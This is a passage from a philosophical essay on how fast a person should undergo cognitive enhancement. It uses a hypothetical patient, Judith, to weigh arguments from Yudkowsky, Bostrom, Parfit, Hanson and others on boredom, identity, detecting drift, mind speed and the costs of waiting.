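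These sums give an immortal person a reason to grow slowly, but it becomes pressing only after thousands of years. Judith can't use them to decide whether her first tenfold increase should take a night or a century. Yudkowsky doesn't put a number on either limit in his rule, and he introduces the lower one as something "one suspects".

### Does a better mind run out of things to do?

The strongest reason to expect boredom from enhancement is that the more someone learns, the less there is left to learn. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. A person who has never seen one can discover that a sequence of moves will swap a few pieces and leave the rest where they were. A second cube is still enjoyable but teaches her less. Even a larger cube, with four squares to a side, won't have the same effect as the first, because she already knows the main idea. A more intelligent person learns that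 idea sooner and sees more quickly that the other puzzles are similar.

But a chimpanzee can't understand the cube at all. Greater intelligence makes some activities too easy and brings others within reach, as Yudkowsky had already argued in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an early essay he later replaced. He thought more intelligent beings would get bored faster with any particular problem, but not with life in general. The question is whether the supply of worthwhile activities grows faster than the speed at which a mind gets through them.

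An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose that Judith at forty could learn 1,000 worthwhile lessons, and gets through 10 a year. Her learning speed rises in proportion to her capacity c, while the supply rises as c^a. At a fixed level of capacity, the supply would last

1,000c^a ÷ 10c = 100c^(a−1) years.

Enhancement makes the supply last longer if a is greater than 1 and run out sooner if a is less than 1. The table shows how long three versions of Judith would take to learn everything within their reach. Both enhanced versions stop at ten times her original capacity. This assumes that they forget nothing they learn and that growth on the century route is smooth.

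| How the supply grows | Unenhanced | Overnight route | Century route |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the square root of capacity (a = ½) | 100 years | 32 years | 86 years |
| In proportion to capacity (a = 1) | 100 years | 100 years | 161 years |
| As the square of capacity (a = 2) | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1,061 years |

In the first row, the Judith on the century route catches up with the supply of lessons in her 86th year. After that, she can learn new lessons only as fast as further visits provide them. She does much better than the overnight Judith, but worse than if she had stayed away from the clinic.

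In each of the other two rows, the century route also has a 61-year advantage over the overnight one. This advantage is less impressive than it looks, because both women eventually learn all the same lessons, and one takes longer only because she spends a century learning more slowly. If the supply of lessons is large, the 61 years hardly matter. In the last row, enhancing at all adds hundreds of years, and choosing the slower route adds only 6 per cent.

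So the important question is which row is closest to the truth. Yudkowsky thinks even the last row is pessimistic. The number of problems a mind could represent grows exponentially with its size, and he calls quadratic growth "ridiculously tiny" by comparison. He also notes that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but humans seem to have far more than four times as many ways to enjoy themselves. Bostrom makes a similar argument about the range of possible lives. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and a sea. Even before anyone had explored, the tribe would have good reason to expect valuable things there.

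Both arguments make the optimistic rows more likely, but neither establishes how fast the supply grows. In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he lacked the mathematics to show this. The comparison with chimpanzees also mixes up individual intelligence with culture. A chess player enjoys a game that other people invented and improved over centuries. If Judith were the only enhanced person, nobody would have composed music or designed games for a mind like hers. She would have to make everything herself, and might find that very few of the many pleasures possible for her existed yet. That would be a reason to grow alongside other people, which might mean growing slowly if they did.

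The example also assumes that Judith forgets nothing. One of Yudkowsky's readers joked that his own life didn't have to keep getting better because he had such a poor memory. Likewise, if Judith has forgotten a novel, she can enjoy its ending again. But forgetting also breaks links to her earlier self. The clinic protects her memory, which preserves those links but may leave her with fewer surprises.

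### Changing what counts as interesting

Judith could also stay interested by changing her interests. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a human mind called Peer lives inside a computer, where a program gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. Now he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 and finds the work completely satisfying. Yudkowsky is horrified by the passage, because the latest table leg teaches Peer nothing new.

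Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do all day, and what would give their lives meaning, once they no longer had to work for what they needed. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), notes that Bostrom spends many pages on whether people with very long lives would run out of interesting things. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom isn't sure whether a person could exhaust art in a billion years, and suggests that people might gradually change their criteria for what is interesting.

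This suggestion involves gradual change in taste rather than capacity. Small shifts would make Judith's life less disjointed than Peer's. But if each shift made slightly more repetitive work seem slightly more absorbing, she could still end up like him, just as Gandhi's pills led to murder. It matters why her taste changes. She has discovered something if she comes to love a difficult composer because she can now hear what he is doing, but not if the clinic simply raises her enthusiasm for woodwork, however carefully.

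In his *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom again compares enhancement to growing up. A happy posthuman promises a present-day human that the change can be just as gradual. This may reassure someone who fears a sudden leap, but it gives her no reason to think a leap would make her later experience worse.

### Three complaints about a leap

People who think that rapid enhancement would spoil experience may have different losses in mind:

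- the person skips stages that would have been worth living through;
- her earlier achievements lose their worth;
- her new powers go unused, or she doesn't understand them.

A treatment could do any one of these without the others, and slowness helps with each to a different extent.

#### Skipped stages

Yudkowsky is drawn to completing each stage. When he plays a computer game, he tries to kill every monster to collect every point. He expects the sad part of a growing life to be having to move on after exploring only a tiny fraction of what one's current mind could enjoy. But this also happens on the slow route. In the example above, Judith at forty has 1,000 lessons within her reach and learns 10 before a second year's treatment changes her again. If leaving a stage unfinished is a serious loss, the century route involves a hundred such losses.

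Many of the unlearned lessons can still be learned later. At 140 Judith can read any novel she could have read at seventy, and if the clinic follows Bostrom's condition that new capacities shouldn't interfere with old ones, she can still play the piano as she did then. But she can't recover the pleasure of finding something hard. A puzzle that once took her three happy weeks may now be obvious. Yudkowsky mentions an absurd solution to Peer's problem, which is to make oneself so stupid that every table leg becomes a challenge again.

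The overnight Judith skips the hard puzzles of the intermediate levels but gets harder ones in their place. If the lower stages are valuable because they stretch her abilities, the higher stages can be valuable for the same reason. She also spends the whole century at a level that the other Judith reaches only at the end. Her century isn't necessarily better than the gradual one, but anyone who counts the skipped stages as a loss should also count the experiences that replace them.

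If neither woman ages, the century route compares better. The Judith who takes it can live through the intermediate stages and still spend as long as she likes at the highest level, whereas the overnight Judith skips those stages and can't go back to them. It therefore makes sense for Judith to grow slowly, provided that she loses little by waiting.

However, this argument doesn't support a hundred stages. A stage adds something only if it offers experiences that neighbouring stages don't, and a mind that is 2.3 per cent more capable probably enjoys much the same things as before. Judith might do better to double her capacity, live at that level for 25 or 30 years, and then double it again. She would get to know each stage properly and reach eight times her original capacity after three treatments.

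The pleasure of improving is also a reason to take fewer than a hundred steps. One of Yudkowsky's laws is that a person's life should get better and better over time. He discusses early studies in which lottery winners were not significantly happier than average people a few years, or even months, after winning. If Judith likewise got used to her new capacities, the overnight treatment might give her one wonderful year and then ninety-nine normal ones, whereas several treatments would give her several wonderful years.

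For this to work, Judith has to notice the improvements. Yudkowsky cites Weber's law, which holds that people typically notice a change in a stimulus only when it exceeds a certain proportion of the original. If Judith could feel only improvements of 10 per cent or more, she would not notice the gains from most of her 2.3 per cent visits. She could instead have about 24 visits of 10 per cent, one every four years or so. Tiny steps make improvement harder to enjoy, even if they may help keep a chain of psychological links unbroken.

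All this depends on her continuing to get used to things. Yudkowsky is reluctant to remove that tendency, partly because comparison with worse events may be part of what makes good ones feel good. But some research suggests that each person drifts back to a level of happiness set largely by her genes. If that meant no change in circumstances could make much lasting difference, he would delete the set level "without a qualm". One reader objected that his own low level of happiness drove him to create things. If the clinic could make the overnight Judith's delight last, she would have much less reason to spread her improvements out.

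#### Overtaken achievements

Suppose Judith spends eight years writing a novel, and after the treatment she could write a better one in two weeks. Agar worries that she would then stop caring about the first novel. A further claim is that the eight years themselves would become less valuable.

Later growth doesn't seem to remove the value of experiences that are already over. A child who spends an afternoon damming a stream has a good afternoon, and building real dams as an adult doesn't make that afternoon bad. If later opinions could remove the value of a past experience, we would have to revise our view of the afternoon whenever the adult changed her mind.

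A defender of the claim might say that the value of a life isn't just the sum of its moments, and Bostrom allows that how well someone's life goes may depend on a wider view of the whole. A scientist's years of failed experiments may look better once they have led to a discovery, and perhaps Judith's novel looks worse if it led to nothing. But on this view, the novel's value depends on how it fits into the rest of her life, not on how quickly she improved afterwards. It could still matter after an overnight change if writing it taught her what she wanted from the treatment, and it could become irrelevant even if she changed slowly.

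Unfinished projects are different. If Judith is halfway through a proof when the clinic makes the rest obvious, she loses the chance to work it out as the person who began it. Yudkowsky separates goals we want mainly for the result from goals we value for the pursuit. Someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should buy one immediately if an alien offers it for thirty dollars, because the patients matter more than her enjoyment of the search. But someone working on a proof for pleasure might reasonably ask the alien not to reveal the solution.

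Judith can protect a project of that kind by finishing it before she goes to the clinic. This is harder on the century route, because she is never between treatments for long. Over a ten-year project on that route, she becomes about 26 per cent more capable. Over thirty years her capacity doubles, so by the time she writes the last chapter of a long novel, she may be embarrassed by the first. Larger steps with long pauses between them would suit her work better than continuous growth.

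#### Powers that nobody has learned to use

The upper limit in Yudkowsky's rule concerns the third complaint. The Judith who is enhanced overnight wakes up with an extraordinary capacity for music but has heard no new music. She can follow arguments that were too long for her before, but she has no practice in constructing them and may not know when to trust them. Her emotions may be too subtle for the words she has.

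At first, then, some of Judith's new capacity goes to waste. She can't start with the most advanced problems because, as Yudkowsky points out, some insights depend on others. It's easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that describes symmetry, if you have already solved the Rubik's Cube. But this is a reason to learn things in a certain order, not to learn them slowly. Judith could solve the cube on Wednesday morning and go on to group theory that afternoon.

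Her early confusion would therefore matter most if it did lasting harm. If More is right that a personality can fragment under changes it can't assimilate, the overnight Judith may be unable to enjoy a symphony or anything else. This would be a much stronger objection to speed than either of the others, because if she lost the ability to have worthwhile experiences, she couldn't make up for it by having better ones later.

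But if the confusion is only temporary, she could take a large step and then rest. A person who moves to a foreign city may spend six months getting lost and then twenty years enjoying it. Yudkowsky would be more cautious about changing minds. He advises people to see what they can achieve by changing the environment first, and then to prefer small cognitive changes to big ones, because big ones go beyond what we can imagine. That is sensible while nobody knows how much change a person can absorb, but it would be less persuasive once some people had taken larger steps and settled down happily.

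### Choosing to go slowly

Judith's clinic offers both routes, so if she takes the slow one she'll know every year that she could have finished already. Another of Yudkowsky's laws is that a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to people who refuse to use it. A reader of *Complex Novelty* argued similarly that if people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, doing so would take no true effort, and learning the old way while pretending the fast method didn't exist wouldn't be a true victory.

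In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky was less worried about artificial difficulties. He saw no philosophical problem with altering people's emotions so that a feeling no longer seemed fake just because they could control it. Seven years later, he warned against offering the easy option at all. His earlier solution would let Judith enjoy the century route even with the overnight treatment available, but the clinic would have to change her feelings about the route as well as her abilities.

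People already enjoy many things that they could do more easily. Someone may happily climb a mountain that has a cable car because she wants to climb it, not just stand at the top. Whether the century route feels contrived likewise depends on what Judith wants from it. If she wants to know what it is like to live at each level, the overnight treatment can't give her that, so refusing it isn't contrived. If she only wants to be ten times as capable, she has no reason to take the slower route.

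The comparison with climbing is also limited, because the climber gets to the top by her own effort, while on both of Judith's routes the clinic does the work. A hundred appointments require more patience than one, but no more skill. Yudkowsky puts great weight on effort, and wants people to race with their own skill and willpower rather than press a button marked "Win". If Judith wants to feel that she has earned her new abilities, she would do better to choose a treatment that makes practice more effective and then practise, even if that took her a month.

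## Does going slowly make mistakes easier to catch?

So far Judith's clinic has mostly done what it promised, but a real clinic would sometimes make mistakes. The last of the five reasons for growing slowly is that somebody could notice a mistake before it did much harm. If the overnight treatment is flawed, Judith will have received all of it by Wednesday morning. On the century route, if somebody finds a flaw after three visits, only those three visits could have harmed her.

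### Why one improvement can upset the rest

Yudkowsky favours enhancement, but in an essay on how hard it is to grow up he argues that mistakes are very likely, because each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and works properly only while they behave roughly as they do now. He uses Williams syndrome to warn against assuming that, because the frontal cortex grew as our ancestors became human, enlarging it further would make us more than human. People with the syndrome, who lack a certain region of chromosome 7, are extremely sociable, often speak early and in complex sentences, and as children don't show the normal fear of strangers. But they struggle with simple problems about shapes, and some never learn arithmetic. Their frontal lobes are about the usual size, while the back of the cortex is smaller. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon in thinking that frontal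 signals about people and words therefore drown out the weaker signals from elsewhere.

Deacon's explanation is uncertain. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested instead that people with the syndrome get more practice at the things they can do. On either account, a change to one part of the brain can affect traits that seem unrelated to it. If Judith asked for sharper reasoning, her attitude to strangers might change too.

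In an interview that The New Atlantis quotes and disputes, the philosopher Allen Buchanan complains that opponents of enhancement picture an organism as "a delicately balanced, harmonious whole". Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on that picture, because changing one part of a badly organised system can also break another. An electrician who moves one switch in an old house with terrible wiring may find that the cooker has stopped working.

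Other readers thought Yudkowsky underestimated how well the brain adapts. People sometimes learn to compensate for severe brain damage, so a brain might also adjust to a small enhancement if it had a few years before the next. This is a good reason to leave time between treatments. But Yudkowsky also worries that each change takes the brain further from the conditions it evolved in and may reduce its tolerance for further change, so the fifth enhancement could be riskier than the first.

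Suppose Judith's first visit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm. If the risk stays the same at every visit, the chance of harm over a hundred visits is about 1 per cent. If the risk grows by another 1 in 10,000 at each visit, the chance is about 40 per cent. Three-quarters of that danger lies in the last fifty visits, after a long run of successes has made everybody relax.

Yudkowsky thinks the problem can be solved. He imagines an AI that understands the whole brain and can improve one part while adjusting everything that depends on it. People who enhanced themselves without such help would be racing to become clever enough to do it skillfully before their brains became too fragile to alter.

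### Why haven't we evolved it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a way to guess which enhancements are most likely to misfire. For any proposed improvement, they ask why we haven't already evolved to be that way. There are three kinds of reassuring answer:

- Circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. This was a heavy cost when food was scarce, but many people today would gladly burn more calories in return for more mental energy.
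- Evolution couldn't have produced the improvement. No animal was ever likely to grow a silicon chip.
- We want something that wouldn't have helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Jealousy and anxiety may have been useful to them, but we might be better off with less of both.

If none of these answers fits, we should suspect a hidden downside. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), a restatement of the original paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe warn that the downside might appear only after a long delay, or might be a subtle decline that is hard to detect or trace to its cause. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists genetically engineered for better memory and which were also more sensitive to pain.

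Buchanan and Russell Powell object to this approach in *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011). They think it exaggerates how well natural selection has designed us. They also argue that the reason a trait evolved is indirect and possibly misleading evidence about the effects of altering it, and that we should instead study what causes what as an organism develops. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their method looks for the places where evolution falls short. They add that if they overrate evolution, they will raise false alarms, but we can be more confident about any enhancement that still passes.

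This answers the first objection better than the second. Someone who is wrong about why a trait evolved could judge a dangerous treatment safe. But both papers present the question as a supplement to clinical trials, and neither treats a good answer as proof of safety.

For Judith, the question is mainly a guide to what to change and what to watch. If the clinic improves her memory, for instance, it should also check how she responds to pain. But one of the examples suggests that small steps can be worse than a single large one. The appendix easily becomes infected, which could be fatal before surgery and antibiotics, so our ancestors might have been better off without one. Yet a smaller appendix seems to make appendicitis more likely, so evolution may have been unable to shrink the organ away gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one operation, avoiding the more dangerous intermediate stages.

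If Judith takes small steps and undoes every one that leaves her worse off, her method is much like natural selection and could get stuck in the same way. One of Yudkowsky's readers described a pupil with a seemingly photographic memory who answered quiz questions by quoting long, irrelevant passages from the textbook. If a better memory is a burden until a person also gets better at sorting what she remembers, a clinic that improved only Judith's memory, and undid the change when she disliked it, might never reach the combination that works. Improving both at once would be a bigger step but might be safer.

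### What small steps make easier, and when they fail

Even so, an old argument favours going slowly. *Philosophy through Science Fiction Stories* connects caution about enhancement with Edmund Burke's defence of political conservatism. The argument is that well-meant changes almost always have unforeseen consequences, some of them disastrous, so any change should be slow and moderate.

Small steps can help in several ways. One is that changing one thing at a time makes it easier to trace an effect to its cause. Suppose Judith starts sleeping badly after the clinic has altered her memory, reasoning, musical understanding and emotions. Any one of the four changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible, which makes fifteen possibilities. If the clinic has altered only her memory, that change is the obvious candidate. It would be just as easy to trace the effect if the change to her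 memory were large.

Small steps also limit the damage any one mistake can do, and they may be easier to reverse, because less of Judith's life has come to depend on the latest change. They give other people time to tell her what she has missed. Another of Yudkowsky's readers took the antidepressant Lexapro, which greatly improved their mood and energy but also drew them into pointless arguments. The reader doubted they would have noticed the new stubbornness if they had been less introspective. A friend arguing with them would probably have noticed it immediately.

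Each of these advantages can fail. Some harms take years to appear. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a gene variant called ε4, which makes diarrhoea less common in childhood but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age. A doctor who examined only children would see the benefit but not the harm. If Judith visits once a year and her first visit causes a harm that takes ten years to show, she will have had about ten more treatments by then, each of which may have done the same harm. To see the results of each visit before the next, she would have to wait ten years between visits, and the whole route would take almost a thousand years. Pace matters here independently of step size, because a hundred tiny steps in one day would give her no warning.

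Steps can also interact. The treatments at visits 12 and 40 may each be harmless alone but cause trouble together, and a hundred visits contain 4,950 such pairs. Testing each treatment when it is given can't rule out a bad interaction with a later one. By visit 60, undoing visit 40 may also do harm, because the twenty later treatments were designed for a brain that visit 40 had already changed. In a 1966 talk quoted in *Genome Editing among Bioethics and Regulatory Practices*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer doubted that anyone could predict where altering ourselves would lead. He expected each small step to lead to another, until the results were beyond our understanding.

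Some changes can't be undone. The clinic may be able to restore Judith's old level of patience, but not the friendship she ended while she had less of it. Yudkowsky imagines people going back to a stored copy of an earlier self, and describes the person the copy replaces as murdered. A reader thought that going back soon after a bad change would be more like losing a day. Frequent checks therefore matter even if a stored copy can be restored perfectly. If Judith went back to a copy from before her last annual visit, she would lose up to a year, but if she had waited twenty years, she would lose a large part of her life.

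And she may no longer want to press it, just as Gandhi would not after taking his pills. Yudkowsky thinks a person might not notice if her goals shifted a little at a time.

### A drift too small to see

Some arithmetic shows how easily that could happen. Suppose that each visit lowers Judith's patience by 1 point on a test. The test isn't very precise. If she took it many times in one week, her scores would scatter around her true level with a standard deviation of 3 points. The clinic tests her after every visit and compares the new score with the previous one. Both scores contain an error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

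√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

To keep the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, the clinic has to ignore falls of less than about 7 points. It will then detect Judith's real loss of 1 point only 8 per cent of the time.

If the clinic compares each new score with her score from before the first visit, the errors are just as large, but the fall grows by a point with every visit.

| Visits so far | Total loss of patience | Chance of an alarm, compared with the previous visit | Chance of an alarm, compared with the baseline |
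|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 5 points | 8% | 32% |
| 10 | 10 points | 8% | 76% |
| 20 | 20 points | 8% | 99.9% |

Twenty comparisons with the previous visit give the clinic twenty chances to notice a change. If we treat them as independent, which is roughly right, at least one will set off an alarm about 80 per cent of the time. But this would happen about 64 per cent of the time even if Judith's patience hadn't changed, so the clinic wouldn't learn much from an alarm.

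The clinic could do better by keeping the result of each comparison and adding up the differences, which amounts to comparing her with the baseline. If her score goes from 60 to 58, then to 61, and then to 57, the changes add up to −3, which is the last score minus the first. The clinic can also make the baseline more accurate by averaging nine tests before the first visit, which raises its chance of catching the drift at the tenth visit from 76 to about 94 per cent.

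Smaller steps don't help with this problem. If Judith loses half a point at each visit, comparing her score with the previous visit's catches the loss only about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than it gives a false alarm. The clinic couldn't miss an overnight loss of 100 points, but it would notice only after she had lost all 100. On the century route, it can stop after she has lost 10 or 20, but only if it checks her against a fixed record. Without that record, small steps may make a large mistake harder to see.

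The record has to be based on a standard that doesn't change. If the clinic asks Judith to rate her patience out of ten, she may give herself a seven every year because her idea of patience is changing as fast as she is. It would be better to record her helping a beginner with a piano piece at forty and again at sixty.

A difference from the baseline may not be a mistake, because Judith goes to the clinic in order to change, and unenhanced people also change over twenty years. To find out whether the treatment is responsible, the clinic would need to follow some unenhanced people for just as long. Even then, it could check only what someone had recorded, so if nobody recorded Judith's sense of humour when she was forty, nobody could be sure whether she had lost it by sixty.

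### Who could keep the record?

An unenhanced copy of Judith, made when she was forty and before her first visit to the clinic, would seem to solve this last problem. The copy could answer questions that nobody had thought to ask in advance, and she would know what used to make Judith laugh.

But if the duplicate goes on living, she will make new friends, forget things and change her mind. After twenty years she will show how Judith turned out without enhancement, which is a useful comparison but not the original baseline. To prevent this, the clinic could keep her in storage and wake her for one day after every visit. She would still change slowly if she remembered those days, and if the clinic reset her each evening, it would repeatedly end whatever life she had had that day. She would also be a person with plans of her own, as Chalmers's case of the copied Dave suggests, and it is hard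 to see what would entitle Judith to keep her in storage just to measure changes in herself.

Judith might instead try each treatment on a copy first. Yudkowsky points out that some kinds of madness might incubate for a while before they became visible. The test would have to last as long as the slowest side effect. It would also expose another person, the copy, to the danger, and he thinks much worse things than death could happen to her.

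The duplicate's judgement would become less useful as Judith grew. Early on, the duplicate could say that Judith had become impatient with people. After a hundred visits, she might be unable to tell whether Judith had lost interest in the garden because of damage or because of something Judith had understood. Giving the duplicate a veto would also raise the difficulties we have already discussed about relying on the original person's approval.

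Using an outside observer avoids the need to copy anyone. Judith's sister could watch her and might see things that Judith couldn't. But if they have lunch every week, the sister is likely to compare Judith with how she was last week, which is the least effective comparison. A cousin who returns after ten years abroad may notice more, but would be relying on ten-year-old memories. The sister is also changing, and she has her own interests, like the wife who preferred her husband docile. Unless she too stops ageing, she won't live to the end of the century route. If she trains a successor, who trains another, their idea of the original Judith could drift just as Judith does.

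So it would be safer to separate the record from the people who judge it. Judith at forty could leave recordings, test results, letters and a list of changes that would alarm her, all of which would stay the same as she changed. After each visit, or at least every few years, the clinic could ask people who had never met her, and so had not got used to her changes, to compare the old recordings with new ones without being told which were which. They might not follow her mathematics, but they could tell whether she had interrupted the beginner at the piano. They would be much less able to judge whether a new passion was worth having, and the old recordings could not settle that.

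## What could set the pace, and who could keep to it?

A hundred years is an arbitrary length for Judith's route, which could just as easily take ten years or a thousand. More, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all recommend going slowly, but More and Yudkowsky give no figure, and Bostrom asks only for gradual change over "an extended period of time". To get a speed limit, Judith would have to tie her pace to something that takes a certain amount of time.

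### Six clocks

At least six things could set the pace of Judith's enhancement. To compare them, suppose that she still wants ten times her present capacity, and that she loses 1 per cent of her links to her earlier self with each 2.3 per cent gain. For any that require a pause after each treatment, suppose she has only four treatments: three that double her capacity and a last one that adds 25 per cent (2 × 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 10).

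| Clock | What it measures | Time to reach ten times | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A floor on connectedness | The share of her links that survives each year | 100 years if she must keep 99%; under 2 years if she must keep half | Limits the yearly loss but not the total |
| Integration | How long she needs to absorb a new ability | 6 years, if each treatment takes 2 years to absorb | Varies between people, and nobody knows it in advance |
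| Maturation | How long a human being takes to grow up | About 20 years, if a tenfold gain counts as growing up once more | Reflects human biology, not what keeps a person the same |
| Side effects | How long the slowest harm takes to appear | 30 years, if harms take up to 10 years to appear | The slowest harm may be slower than anyone expects |
| Friends and family | How far she has moved from the people she loves | As long as they like, or never if one of them refuses | Gives other people a veto |
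| Generations | How far each generation moves from its parents | About 300 years, at 25% per generation | Judith herself never gets there |

The answers range from under two years to never. Better information would narrow the range, but the answers would still differ because the clocks measure different things.

Requiring a minimum level of connectedness protects less than it seems to. Parfit's standard of strong connectedness requires only half the usual links over a day, so the clinic could fit 68 visits into one day and finish on the next. A stricter minimum would slow Judith down, but in this example she would still end up with 37 per cent of her original links. To keep more of them, she would have to stop earlier or lose less at each visit.

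Bostrom's comparison with growing up doesn't show that enhancement should take twenty years, though it makes that number a natural guess. Children take that long partly because their bodies have to grow, and they change far more between birth and three than between seventeen and twenty. If Judith copied that pattern, she would change most at the beginning, when she knew least about the treatment.

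Waiting ten years between treatments to check for side effects favours large steps, because the wait is the same however small the treatment. Four treatments take thirty years and a hundred take 990. But she loses about 26 per cent of her links in a single doubling, which a 99 per cent floor would forbid. The ten-year figure is also only a guess. Kusterbeck (2024), in *Ethical Debate over Research on Enhancement of Brain Function*, quotes Markus Ploesser, an executive at Open Mind Health, as saying that the field lacks comprehensive long-term data on enhancing the brains of healthy people.

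Friends and family could stop her altogether. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her most central preferences, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even if he had a lot to gain. Bostrom considers this a special case. He thinks most people could keep their commitments after enhancement and complete many of their projects better and more reliably.

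Delay can also harm Judith, so the slowest clock may not be the safest one to follow. She goes on forgetting while she waits, and Fun Theory's rule is to avoid growing too slowly as well as too fast. The economist Robin Hanson gives another reason in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. He expects brains to become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so that after a few centuries of experience an em could no longer compete with younger ones. Hanson assumes that nobody can redesign an em beyond a few tweaks, and Judith's clinic might do better. If it couldn't, she would spend most of a 990-year route going through changes she could no longer adapt to, however small.

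Since no single rate serves every good, the clinic could improve Judith's memory immediately and alter her emotions much more slowly. She could also set conditions instead of dates, and have the next treatment only when she was comfortable with the last one, her test results showed no unexplained change from her baseline, and her sister had had time to object. This rule would let her go faster when things were going well.

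### Calendar time and experienced time

Each of these clocks treats a calendar year as a year of Judith's life, which might not be true of an uploaded mind. Hanson expects the typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed. If we set aside whether Judith would survive being uploaded, at that speed she would live through twenty years in

20 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = 7.3 days.

A law requiring twenty calendar years between treatments would make her wait through 20,000 years of experience, while one requiring twenty years of experience would delay her by about a week of calendar time. Which law makes sense depends on the purpose of the wait.

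Judith absorbs a new ability by using it, so integration takes experienced time. Any minimum level of connectedness should probably be measured in experienced time too, since she forgets things and changes her mind as she lives. If an uploaded Judith lived through a thousand years in one calendar year, a rule that she keep 99 per cent of her links each calendar year would let her lose only 1 per cent in all that time. Growing up also takes experience, although she would need teachers who ran at her speed.

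Friendship needs time that both people share. If Judith's sister phoned every Sunday, Judith would experience about nineteen years between calls. Hanson thinks ems could change speed by moving to different hardware, so Judith could slow down to take the call, but she would still have nineteen years of other experiences before the next one.

To catch mistakes, the clinic has to track both her subjective time and calendar time. If her goals drift as she thinks, a check-up for each subjective year would have to take place about every nine hours. Human assessors who spent eight hours comparing recordings would finish eleven months too late in her subjective time, unless the clinic paused her while they worked. But news from outside, such as a slower scientist's discovery that the treatment is dangerous, arrives in calendar time.

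A society that takes one step per generation also needs to pace its steps by calendar time if anyone outside it is to have time to react. If uploaded children grew up at 1,000 times human speed, the three-century plan would take less than four months.

A mind could also run slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest ems, a ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, a century would pass for Judith in a third of a second. She could wait for other people to test a treatment, but she would have no time to get used to one.

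#### Is a fast life a long one?

It is less clear how much Judith would benefit from twenty years packed into a week. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen doubts the common assumption that the pleasures and pains of a fast mind count for as much as those of a slow one, though he concentrates on pain. He distinguishes how long someone believes an experience lasted from how long it felt. A false belief about the length of a pain clearly doesn't make it better or worse, and he argues that how long it felt doesn't matter in itself either.

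Mogensen considers a theory that time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said it seemed like five minutes before the car stopped. Mogensen accepts that the theory may explain this feeling well. But a pain isn't worse merely because your thoughts move faster while you have it.

The usual reply is to imagine computers that run the same simulated life at different speeds. Every experience feels the same on each run, so every run seems to contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. Mogensen answers that experiences can match moment by moment and still differ in value. For example, if one mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second and another such mind feels the same pain for two, every moment of the shorter pain has an indistinguishable counterpart in the longer one, yet the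 longer pain is worse.

In a forum discussion of *Welfare and Felt Duration*, a reader suggests imagining two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other. The example doesn't rely on any controversial theory about minds and computers, but it will probably persuade only people who already thought the speed of the simulation didn't matter.

The safeguards don't depend on who is right, because Judith gets the same practice with her new abilities whether or not her week contains twenty years' worth of pleasure. But if Mogensen is right, and what he says about pain also applies to pleasure, running faster is a poor way to make up for years spent waiting.

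### What waiting costs

Even if nothing goes wrong on a slow route, Judith may die before she gets the full benefit, and until then she lives with lesser capacities than she could have had.

How much this matters depends mainly on whether she is still ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) discusses a similar problem, when to develop superintelligent AI. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and argues that for people now alive, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to a post with the same title on the website LessWrong, his model gives a person who doesn't age a lifespan of about 1,400 years, based on how rarely healthy 20-year-olds die.

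That figure implies a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,400. If the clinic stops Judith's ageing first, she has a 7 per cent chance of dying before the end of the century route. Over three centuries the chance is 19 per cent, and over 990 years it is slightly more than half. The overnight route wouldn't prevent a fatal accident either, but she would at least have had her new capacities before it happened.

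Some arithmetic shows when a delay is worth it. Suppose a treatment would only improve Judith's mind, and that by waiting ten years she loses half of what each of those years could have been worth. She gives up the equivalent of five enhanced years. If a mistake would cost her the whole of her remaining life, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than

5 ÷ (the number of years she has left).

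The delay is worthwhile for someone with 1,400 years left if it removes just 0.4 percentage points of risk, but for someone with 45 years left it has to remove about 11. Caution is therefore easier to justify for someone who has stopped ageing.

Waiting for a safer treatment can be pointless if the patient needs the treatment to stay alive. Suppose Judith has a disease that will kill her within five years, and the only cure is an overnight transformation that kills one patient in five. The clinic expects to reduce that to one in a hundred, but not for ten years. She won't live to have the safer version, so if she wants to survive, she should take the risky one.

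For AI, Bostrom often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Judith could do something similar by stopping her ageing at once and taking her time over her mind. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and a ten-year wait in which nobody examined Judith would be such a pause.

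In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65. Someone who rushes to build superintelligence risks other people's lives as well as her own. This objection carries less weight against Judith, who mainly risks her own.

### When others go faster

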